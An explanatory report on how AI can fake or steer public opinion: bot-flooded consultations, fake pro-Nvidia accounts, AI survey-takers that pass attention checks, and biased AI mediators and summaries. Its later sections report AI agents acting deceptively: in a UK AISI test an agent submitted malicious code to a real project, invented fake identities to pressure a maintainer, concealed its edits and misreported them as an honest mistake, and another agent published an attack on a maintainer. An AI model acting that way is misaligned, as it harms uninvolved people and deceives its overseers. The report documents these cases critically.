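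AI can also fake letters to politicians. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators, on six issues including gun control and education. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Legislators answered the AI's emails less often than the students', but the gap was less than two percentage points. This suggests that staff took the AI's emails for real ones, though many offices send standard answers, and a reply doesn't show that anyone changed a vote. Today's models write much better than GPT-3.

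### Fake comments in real decisions

UK officials caught the largest recent flood of fake responses in a late 2023 public consultation on smoking and youth vaping, which included a plan to restrict disposable vapes. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reported that bots (automated programs) had sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses. The bots' answers didn't follow the path a person filling in the form would have taken, and many were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses.

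The story became news in October 2026, when Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the bots in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls it the first peer-reviewed evidence of automated interference on this scale in a formal public health consultation. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the researchers learned through a freedom of information request that all but two of the 90,835 responses answered only three questions, and nearly all of them opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Counting them would have put 81.3% of respondents against restrictions, but without them 79.6% were in favour. The government left them out and the ban went ahead.

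The study does not identify the technology behind the responses, though *The Guardian* attributed them to AI bots. The responses contained only ticked boxes, so a simple program could have produced them. The researchers could not identify the sender, but they thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign and noted that the tobacco industry had used mass submissions before. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from organised campaigns.

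In Ohio there were far fewer fakes, but the side they supported won. Open Road Renewables wanted to build Crossroads, a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County. Doug Herling, a vice-president at the company, found at least 34 public comments from opponents who had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county. Canary Media looked up all 34 names in voter records and an online directory for *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026). Only one matched a person in the right town, and an email to that person bounced. The article doesn't mention AI, and one person could have typed 34 short comments in an afternoon.

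Herling also removed anonymous and duplicate comments, and found that more than 78% of the remaining commenters supported the project. Support was 58% within the county and 44% in the three townships where the solar farm would stand. He works for the developer, and some of the anonymous opponents he removed may have been real. Even so, his figures are far from the ten-to-one opposition a local campaign group had claimed.

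In March 2026 the Ohio Power Siting Board, which decides on energy projects, refused the permit. The regulators acknowledged the suspicious comments but deferred to local governments' opposition, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news item *Ohio Blocks Big Solar Farm, Despite Apparently Fake Public Comments*. So the fakes probably did not sway the board directly, but they may have mattered earlier. The board's staff had supported the project until Cardington, one of the three townships, voted two to one against it after one trustee changed his position. If inflated claims of opposition helped to change his mind, they could have stopped a $98 million project, but nobody has shown that they did.

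Genuine comments don't necessarily carry more weight in Ohio. Open Road withdrew an earlier solar project that most commenters had supported, after the board's staff relied on local governments' objections. Yet the state approved a gas plant to power data centres despite a backlash from local voters (Canary Media, *Ohio OKs gas plant for data centers despite local voter backlash*). Residents' influence seems to depend more on what a developer wants to build than on how many residents object.

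Some fakes use the names of real people. In 2023 Ohioans discovered their names on letters in favour of fracking in state parks. An official letter on the Ohio House website urged the commission handling the pending applications to deny them without waiting for more people to find that someone had used their names. Three years later, regulators had done little to stop the problem, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

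AI companies were clearly involved in two Californian cases. In June 2025 Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules meant to phase out gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. In a report published on GovTech, the *Los Angeles Times* used public records to trace those comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". In the San Francisco Bay Area, an AI software company sent at least 85 letters opposing a similar rule. Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026) reports the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s finding that ten of the people named on the letters had not authorised them.

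It is less clear how much of the writing AI did. The 85 were form letters, which need no AI. Some of the 20,000 comments may have come from people who let software write them but agreed with every word, as in the "cyborg propaganda" that Kunst and colleagues describe.

It is also unclear whether the comments decided either case. Two of the seven opponents on the Southern California board would have had to switch for the rules to pass, and the board had other reasons to hesitate. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) describes a gas company, property interests and local officials speaking against the rules in person. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that members worried about the cost to property owners and the strain on the electricity grid. Campaigners for the rules still want an investigation, according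 to Canary Media. In the Bay Area, regulators recommended a delay, and a group accused of using AI against the rule claimed victory. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group had received $150,000 from the oil company Chevron.

### The accounts that took Nvidia's side

Fake supporters can also appear where nobody has asked for comments. Since November 2025, more than 400 apparently fake accounts have posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, generally siding with the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Model Republic, a site run by The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, exposed them in November 2026 in *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*. The accounts mainly attacked export controls, which limit the AI chips American companies can sell to China. They also played down chip smuggling, criticised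 Anthropic's views on AI safety, and defended Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after a damaging news story about him.

Most of them posed as ordinary Americans, including day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil artist. X listed about 80% as based in the United States, but warned that nearly all of those locations might be wrong. Dozens of the accounts replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former national security official who wants tighter controls. Six accounts defended Huang in almost the same words, and one posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes.

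Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. The same accounts have promoted the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, so whoever runs them probably works for several clients. These findings help identify who ran the accounts, but not who paid for the posts about Nvidia. A company spokesperson said that Nvidia had recently learned of the accounts and had tried but so far failed to identify their source. Nvidia's investors and its would-be customers in China also gain from chip sales, so the content of the posts doesn't show that Nvidia ordered them. It doesn't show that AI wrote them either, since people working from a script would repeat themselves in the same way.

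A second campaign used real people. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to share articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Some articles defended chip sales to China, and others attacked people who worry about AI, calling them "doomers". Most posts did not mention payment.

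The evidence comes from the influencers' links, which took readers to articles through a tracking address that recorded which influencer had sent them. Many of these links ended in a label naming Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for results such as clicks and sign-ups. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred such links also invited followers to join the firm as paid influencers. Urban Legend declined to comment.

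The evidence about who the clients were is much weaker. One post was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI, a group connected to Leading the Future's main donors. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser at Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI. Several promoted Nvidia's interests, for example by sharing an interview with Huang, but the links do not show who paid for those campaigns.

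Both campaigns could make opponents of chip sales feel outnumbered, even if insults from strangers are unlikely to change a lawmaker's mind. That matters if, as Kuran argued, people speak up only when they expect others to join them. The influencers may be better at creating that impression because they have real followers, and they would also pass any test of whether an account belongs to a human.

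### What AI swarms would change

In a January 2026 *Science* article on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues argue that fakes like these belong to an older, clumsier generation. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose accounts posed as Americans, needed hundreds of staff. Cheaper bots needed fewer people, but they repeated a script, and their controllers had to make every change of plan.

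In a swarm, an AI agent would run each account and keep a record of what it had posted and whom it had talked to. The agents could work out which communities were open to a message, join them, and spend months discussing football or gardening before bringing up that message. They could try many versions of an argument and share the one that got the best response. One person could set the goal and leave the agents to coordinate with each other.

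This is mostly a forecast. Better writing solves only some of a faker's problems, because investigators have relied on several kinds of clue in the cases so far.

| What exposed the fakes | Where | Could AI remove the clue? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated wording | Net neutrality, Nvidia accounts | Yes, by writing every message differently |
| Forms filled in as no person would | UK vapes | Yes, if an AI agent fills in the form the way a person does |
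| Many responses from few internet addresses | UK vapes | Not by itself, because the sender has to obtain more addresses |
| Names that match no local resident | Ohio solar | Not by itself, because the sender has to use real residents' names |
| People who deny sending a letter | Net neutrality, Bay Area | No, but somebody has to ask them |

Checks on wording will therefore catch fewer fakes over time, while checks on identity should stay useful for longer. A sender who uses real people's names instead of invented ones creates thousands of potential witnesses, as the marketing firms did in 2017. Proof that a commenter is human could also help, but it has drawbacks. The table also includes only fakes that somebody noticed. Maani told *The Guardian* that future campaigns will be harder to catch and that nobody will know about the ones that succeed.

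A swarm on social media would still need an audience. A 2023 study of the Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure, and it detected no effect on people's attitudes or votes. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms could do better by working their way into communities. They may be right, but the failures of Doppelgänger and Spamouflage suggest that doing so would be slow.

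Officials are obliged to look at what they receive in a public consultation, so someone with 5,000 convincing fake residents would probably gain more by using them to write to a planning department than to post on X. A small town may receive only a few dozen genuine letters about a project, so even a hundred good fakes could outnumber them.

### Dismissing real opponents

Fake accounts can also hurt the side they appear to support. In August 2026 X reported that about 200 suspected Chinese accounts had been posting against data centres, and some commentators used the report to dismiss opponents in general. But even if X was right about every account, 200 accounts can't explain the opposition that Gallup found nationwide, or the local votes in November to limit data centres.

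The commentators took a real report about a few accounts and claimed it applied to millions of people, which costs much less than running a network of fakes. A company could in principle go further by creating clumsy fake opponents of its own project and waiting for somebody to expose them.

Research by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno helps to explain why politicians can succeed by dismissing true stories as fake. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about real political scandals and then saw possible responses from the politician. In some, the politician suggested that nobody could know what was true with so much misinformation around. In others, the politician blamed the story on enemies and called on supporters to rally. Both kinds of response worked across party lines, and neither lowered people's general trust in the media.

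Blaming Chinese bots could both make residents' objections look doubtful and present them as a foreign attack. The politicians in the experiments were lying about a specific story, but the commentators had a real report to point to, which probably makes their accusation more convincing. The experiments tested ordinary voters' opinions, so they don't show how a planning official would react, although the official in the earlier flooding example discounted comments on suspicion alone.

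A European dispute shows how hard such accusations can be to settle. An EU consultation on taxing vapes drew 18,480 responses, and the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman dismissed the citizens behind them as "corporate sock puppets". A columnist in The Critic replied that the taxes would affect tens of millions of people, and that 4.6 million had answered an EU consultation on changing the clocks. The columnist also thought a professional bot campaign would have produced far more than 18,000 responses. This last argument is weak, because the Bay Area campaign sent only 85 letters. But Bregman's charge still needs evidence about the responses themselves, such as the duplicates and internet addresses that exposed the bots in the UK.

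Even in the UK case, the government had too much power over which responses counted. The health department threw out 76% of the responses, almost all of which opposed its proposal, and refused to release the data that Maani and Gilmore needed to check its decision. The decision was very probably right, because 90,833 people are unlikely to all answer the same three questions and agree almost unanimously. But a less honest government could use the same procedure to discard responses from real opponents, and outsiders would have no way to tell. Herling's count in Ohio has a similar weakness, though he had to defend it under cross-examination.

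Opponents are much harder to dismiss when they act through a process that checks who they are. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, needed valid signatures to force their referendum. Officials could compare each signature with the list of registered voters, so nobody had to guess how many of the signers were bots.

### When officials don't count

Flooding US federal agencies with comments works less well than the figure of 22 million suggests. The Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how agencies make rules, does not require them to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine, who both had to read and answer public comments when they held federal posts, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that agencies focus on the substance of each distinct argument, so a million copies of a letter add nothing to the first.

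That is fortunate, because the counts are poor evidence. Until recently, people could raise the number of submitted comments shown on regulations.gov, the government's main website for comments on regulations, to any figure they liked. The number of comments published there has also risen, from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. Marcum and Paine attribute the growth to very large campaigns on a few proposals. Proposals still rarely draw more than 100,000 comments.

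However, AI can supply substance as well as volume. If a company had a model write 100,000 comments, each with its own argument, one person spending five minutes on each would need more than four years of full-time work to read them. Good arguments are useful whoever wrote them, but most of these would be variations on a few points, and a resident's letter about her own well might be hard to find among them. An agency could use AI to sort the comments, but the results would depend heavily on how well the software recognised new points.

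The federal rule also doesn't protect the decisions over which local residents have the most leverage. State legislators and township trustees want to know how many voters are angry. The UK government reported its consultation results as percentages, so 90,835 ticked forms could have reversed the apparent result.

Ignoring the number of comments protects an agency from 18 million fake ones, but it also means that the people who sent the 800,000 original comments on net neutrality could not win by outnumbering the other side. In such a process, residents who oppose a data centre would do better to pay an engineer to show that the local water supply can't support it than to collect another 10,000 letters.

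## Could AI capture opinion polls and citizens' deliberations?

Officials who distrust the letters they receive can instead find out what residents think by commissioning a poll, or by bringing some residents together to discuss the question and report a view, as a citizens' assembly does. But somebody still has to write the question, run the discussion, summarise it and count the answers. A company that controlled any of these jobs could change the result even if every resident answered sincerely.

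Suppose a town has three options: no data centre, a data centre with strict limits on water use, or the company's own plan, which has no such limits. Of the residents, 40% prefer them in that order, 35% like the company's plan best and no data centre least, and 25% like the limits best but would take the company's plan over no data centre. If a poll asks people to choose between the limits and the company's plan, the limits win by 65% to 35%. If it asks them to choose only between the company's plan and no data centre, the plan wins by 60% to 40%. The company can therefore win an accurately counted poll, without changing anyone's mind, by leaving out the option that would beat its plan.

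This trick is much older than AI, but AI software can also pose as the people answering, replace them, run their discussion or write the summary that officials read.

### AI that poses as survey respondents

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that takes online surveys by itself. For each survey, it gives an AI model an invented identity and a record of the model's earlier answers. The program also pauses as if reading, moves the mouse and makes typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which survey companies use to catch careless people and simple bots. One question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also declined nearly all the tasks that are easy for AI but too hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution.

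When Westwood added one instruction telling the program to favour Republicans, the share of its invented people who backed the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%. The parties these invented people claimed to belong to hardly changed, so a pollster who checked the sample's political balance would have noticed nothing odd.

Very few fake respondents are needed to change the result of a close poll. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 fakes could reverse it. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fakes would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign.

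In the earlier example, where 55% of a town opposed the data centre, a poll of 400 adults would find about 220 against and 180 in favour. Adding 41 fake supporters would give the company a narrow majority in the poll. To get a real majority in the town, the company would have to change the minds of more than a thousand residents.

Fake respondents would first have to get into the poll, and Westwood did not show that they could. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel, where a company tracks each member's devices and behaviour over many surveys. (The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise the company.) The objection is good, but it applies less to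 surveys that anyone can join through an advert.

Estimates of how many AI respondents are already taking surveys vary widely. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific built a tool to detect them, and it flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. It flagged 16% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but those answers were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned bots. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check Prolific's tool, though his critics point out that he hasn't released his own program's code.

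A different team found higher rates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Respondents failed tests for AI 6% of the time on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. Verified humans failed about 2% of the time, so most failures on Mechanical Turk were probably not honest mistakes.

People who lie to earn survey payments are probably still a bigger problem for polls than AI, and they have already spoiled at least one well-known result. A 2024 YouGov poll for the Bible Society found that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least once a month, up from 8% in 2018. YouGov later discovered that fraudulent respondents had changed the main result by a few percentage points, which could account for most of the rise. It did not say whether any of them had used AI. The Bible Society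 withdrew its report, as Research Live reported in *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. YouGov says that it has since strengthened its checks on identity and duplicate accounts, and that under 1% of its UK panel now fails them.

YouGov also explained that fraud does the most damage in groups with few genuine respondents. A poll of one small town might have the same weakness, since even a large national panel may have only a few dozen members there.

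Checks that catch dishonest people won't necessarily catch AI. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three kinds of check on a survey of 11,114 Americans. Before any checks, 7% of respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions, which almost nobody would do honestly. Removing everyone who fell for trap questions, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station, cut this to 1%, but Westwood's program never fell for this kind of question. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched voter records raised the figure to 12%, because many honest people wouldn't give their details and some fraudsters gave details that matched.

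Fraud is much harder when the pollster chooses whom to ask. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and polling estimates that someone with five AI-run accounts might make $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join. Pew invites people by post at randomly chosen addresses, and a member who used AI to answer its surveys would make about $22. A data centre company trying to sway a poll wouldn't care about the payments, but it couldn't sign up fake residents for a panel chosen this way.

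### Replacing the public with a simulation

Some companies ask an AI model how the public would answer a poll instead of asking people. This practice, called silicon sampling, isn't fraud if the company is open about it. But simulated residents can't refuse anything, so a council that relied on them would be consulting the model's maker and whoever wrote its instructions. A developer could also run the simulation many times with slightly different instructions and publish only the result it liked best.

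The simulations aren't very accurate yet. Pew's methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, says studies have found that simulations stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate how much people disagree. Understating disagreement especially helps an operator, because it makes opponents seem fewer or milder than they are. FiftyPlusOne, which averages polls, refuses to include simulated ones. Its explanation, *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*, cites a paper in which every model tested made Kamala Harris look more popular than high-quality polls did in 2024.

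American pollsters have also tried to keep AI-generated answers separate from people's answers. In June 2026 their professional association, AAPOR, amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) to say that AI-generated answers don't come from participants. Researchers have to label such answers and shouldn't call the result a poll or survey.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group's statement

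In a deliberation, people hear each other's reasons before they report a view. Researchers at Google DeepMind described an AI mediator for this in the journal *Science* in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion could produce agreement. It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
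2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several statements that the whole group might support.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings to decide which drafts do best.
4. The members rate the result and write criticisms of it.
5. The language model writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and the system selects among them in the same way before the members give their verdict.

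In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together after the discussion. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) notes that the groups discussed divisive subjects, including Brexit and immigration. Successful statements included points from people who disagreed with the majority as well as the majority's view.

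Members can limit the machine's influence by criticising and rejecting statements that misrepresent them. But a group could often accept several different statements. Residents might all agree that "a data centre should bring jobs and protect the water supply", and also that "nobody should build a data centre until the company proves the water supply is safe". The first would help a company get a permit, while the second would delay it. If the company ran the mediator, it could adjust the selection in step 3 to favour the first. The members would sincerely approve that statement and never know that they might have preferred a draft the system had discarded.

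### Can an AI moderator steer a group?

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* that an AI moderator can change a group's decision even when nobody wants it to. They put 879 people into groups of three to divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. In each of three rounds, the members chatted by text for five minutes and then each proposed a division. Groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went.

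The first experiment compared three AI models as moderators, and the second compared two styles of AI moderation against having no moderator. AI moderators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. In a town's $1 million community fund, a shift that size would move $55,000.

Participants preferred having a moderator, mostly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the survey answers nor the transcripts showed that people took part more equally. Participants also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the moderator had influenced the result. They might therefore approve of a discussion even when a company had used the moderator to steer it.

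The steering result needs some caution because Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, and comparing many charities under several conditions will produce a few large differences by chance. The experiment also had no human moderators for comparison, and they may steer groups just as much. Nobody tried to make the AI push a group as far as it could, so 5.5 points isn't an upper limit. A citizens' assembly that met for several weekends would give a moderator more chances to influence people than a five-minute chat, but it would also give members more time to notice the influence.

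### What a summary leaves out

Officials rarely read everything that participants say, so whoever writes the summary has a lot of influence. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 AI models summarised 3,000 written opinions collected from Americans on ten public questions. The models tended to under-represent minority views, and the order of the opinions affected their summaries.

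To score so many summaries, the researchers trained another AI model on 4,500 human judgements. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement), though the other AI models tested as judges did worse. The bias towards the majority is therefore better established than its exact size.

Order can matter in parliaments too. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that an AI summary of a debate may under-represent people because of when they spoke, regardless of what they said. If a company knew where in the order a model tended to favour submissions, it could time its own to match. Even some supporters of AI in deliberation accept that these problems are serious. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for better methods of preserving disagreement and for people to keep oversight of the process.

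US agencies already use AI to process public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to classify each comment as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. No outside company controls the results in either example. Former officials worry that courts may overturn rules made this way, because agencies must give reasons for their decisions and it is usually impossible to say how an AI model reached its answer.

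Sorting errors could matter even if they were unintentional. Suppose 600 people object to a project and 400 support it, but many objectors write something like "I'm not against data centres, but this one would drain our wells". If the software labels 200 of these letters neutral, the official sees a tie. Such errors would matter most to local councillors, who pay more attention than federal agencies do to how many letters are on each side.

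### Helping people accept defeat

An operator may also want people to accept a decision that went against them. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent, and democracies need it because every vote disappoints somebody. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI-built display could increase it.

They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half then saw a display of other people, arranged by an AI model's prediction of how strongly each would support the proposal. They could click on a person to hear them talk about their life and work, in recordings collected by an AI interviewer. All the participants then saw the supposed result of the vote.

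The researchers made the result go against what each participant wanted, and chose the people in the display to match that result. Someone who supported the higher minimum wage, for example, saw a crowd that was mostly against it.

People who saw the display trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 76% of people. They also felt they understood the decision better, and they saw those who disagreed with them as more rational. They were somewhat more willing to comply with the decision (by 0.34 standard deviations), but this result was less certain. Their support for the policies themselves didn't measurably change.

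A better procedure ought to achieve much of this. Losing voters usually learn only that they lost, whereas these participants heard the other side's reasons from real people, and those who had given an interview could correct the AI's prediction of their views. A council that had held an honest vote would have good reason to show residents something similar.

But the majority these participants learned to trust didn't exist. Some suspected the percentages weren't real, and one decided the profiles were genuine after hearing a recording of their own voice. The profiles were genuine, but the researchers had selected them to fit a result chosen in advance. A company could do the same to residents after a rigged consultation, using only true stories from real neighbours. The company would be manufacturing consent to its decision, in this report's terms, without persuading anyone that it was right.

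The display had a much weaker effect on participants who had given an interview themselves, raising their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If that's right, the display would work least well on the residents who had put the most effort into opposing a project, who are also the most likely to organise a referendum or go to court. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone would do either, and its estimates are rough because it had only 181 participants.

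### Has anyone captured a poll or a citizens' assembly?

There is no documented case of an operator using AI to capture an opinion poll or a citizens' deliberation. In the experiments, researchers found weaknesses that an operator could exploit.

In the closest recent case, an unknown company called Median Strategies published at least three invented election polls in August 2026. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, shared one that showed her about 12 points ahead and said her campaign was gaining momentum. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026), in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, report that the company soon admitted the polls were fake and called them a social experiment. They don't mention any use of AI, and nobody has established who ran the company.

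The lack of known cases of capture is only mildly reassuring. Investigators exposed fake letters by finding duplicates and looking up names, but a missing poll question or a discarded draft leaves no such traces. AAPOR's code would help partly, because it requires pollsters to publish their exact questions, their sponsor and how they used AI. A reader could then see that the data centre poll never mentioned limits on water use. But readers would find it much harder to spot a point left out of a summary, unless the organisers also published everything the participants said.

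Basic checks did work against Median Strategies. *The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne left the company's polls out of their databases because it hadn't explained who ran it or how it had done the polling, and it didn't reply when they asked. Mary Radcliffe, who made the decision for FiftyPlusOne, said polling is an industry built on trust and admitted that the company might have been able to give plausible answers to her questions.

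## Do AI agents shape opinion on their own behalf?

In the cases described so far, a person or company wanted something and may have used AI to get it. But an AI agent that works for days with little supervision might try to change somebody's mind without being asked, because that looks like the easiest way to finish its job. Agents appear to have done this at least twice in 2026. Each agent needed one person's approval and tried to get it by unfair means. Neither tried to sway an electorate.

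### The fake accounts in the UK test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. In one run Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real open-source software project unrelated to the test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent submitted malicious code to the project, researched the volunteers who maintained it, and created several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the agent called the problem an honest mistake and pretended to fix it.

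The project never accepted the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It also found that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. The agent needed one maintainer's approval, much as a property developer needs a council's. It tried to get it by astroturfing, inventing people who seemed to think the maintainer should approve the code.

The conditions made this more likely. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and never told them not to deceive people. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, but many of these actions were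 hacking attempts that didn't involve persuading anyone.

Although the institute was testing the agents separately, one also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. This is a crude version of the coordination that Schroeder and colleagues expect from AI swarms, except that no person had given the agents a shared goal of deceiving anyone.

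### Did the agent know the maintainer was real?

During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this mistake explained what the model did. The researchers recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation and edited the summary that the model used as its memory of earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

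After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said this would cause harm. Asking an agent whether it would manipulate people is therefore a poor way to find out.

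The model often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as treating signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. The clearly invalid reasons always favoured carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they admit motives are hard to establish. They don't report any sign that the model was trying to win supporters for itself.

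The researchers then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 made no attempt, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have tried more often if the attack had been easier.

Anthropic's newer models almost never attacked. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum, but the institute can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. The newer models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret. In 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have thought that nobody could get hurt.

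### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Five months before the UK test, another agent made its dispute with a software maintainer public. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code meant to make part of the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires human involvement in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent then published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him and treating his decision as prejudice against AI.

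Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog frequently about its work. When it asked about a maintainer's comment, the operator usually told it to respond on its own. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

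The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a programming "God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. It contained no instruction to harm anyone, and it included an instruction not to be unpleasant. The agent could edit this file, so the operator may not have written every line.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. The agent's code, attack and later apology all came within one 59-hour period of activity, and it researched and wrote faster than a person could have. But the operator could have sent it messages at any time during that period, and no outsider can verify the operator's account of events. Even if the agent did act without direction,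 the operator had given it a combative personality and a place to publish, then stopped paying attention.

The attack did persuade some people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its post and not to his account. His estimate was informal, and some of those commenters may have already disliked matplotlib's policy. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article that attributed AI-invented quotes to Shambaugh, and later withdrew the article. The maintainers still didn't accept the agent's code, and eventually decided that the improvement wasn't worth having.

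### The model people wanted back

OpenAI's GPT-4o gained far more support than either agent, apparently without trying. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed it from the menu. Users protested, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying customers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

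*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. A few thousand devoted users could have written most of them. Some users were emotionally attached to GPT-4o. *The GPT-4o Shock*, a 2025 study of reactions in different countries, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and compared the model to a close friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment in 27% of 1,482 posts. It also describes users with practical reasons to object, who had spent a long time building their work around GPT-4o and lost access to the model without warning.

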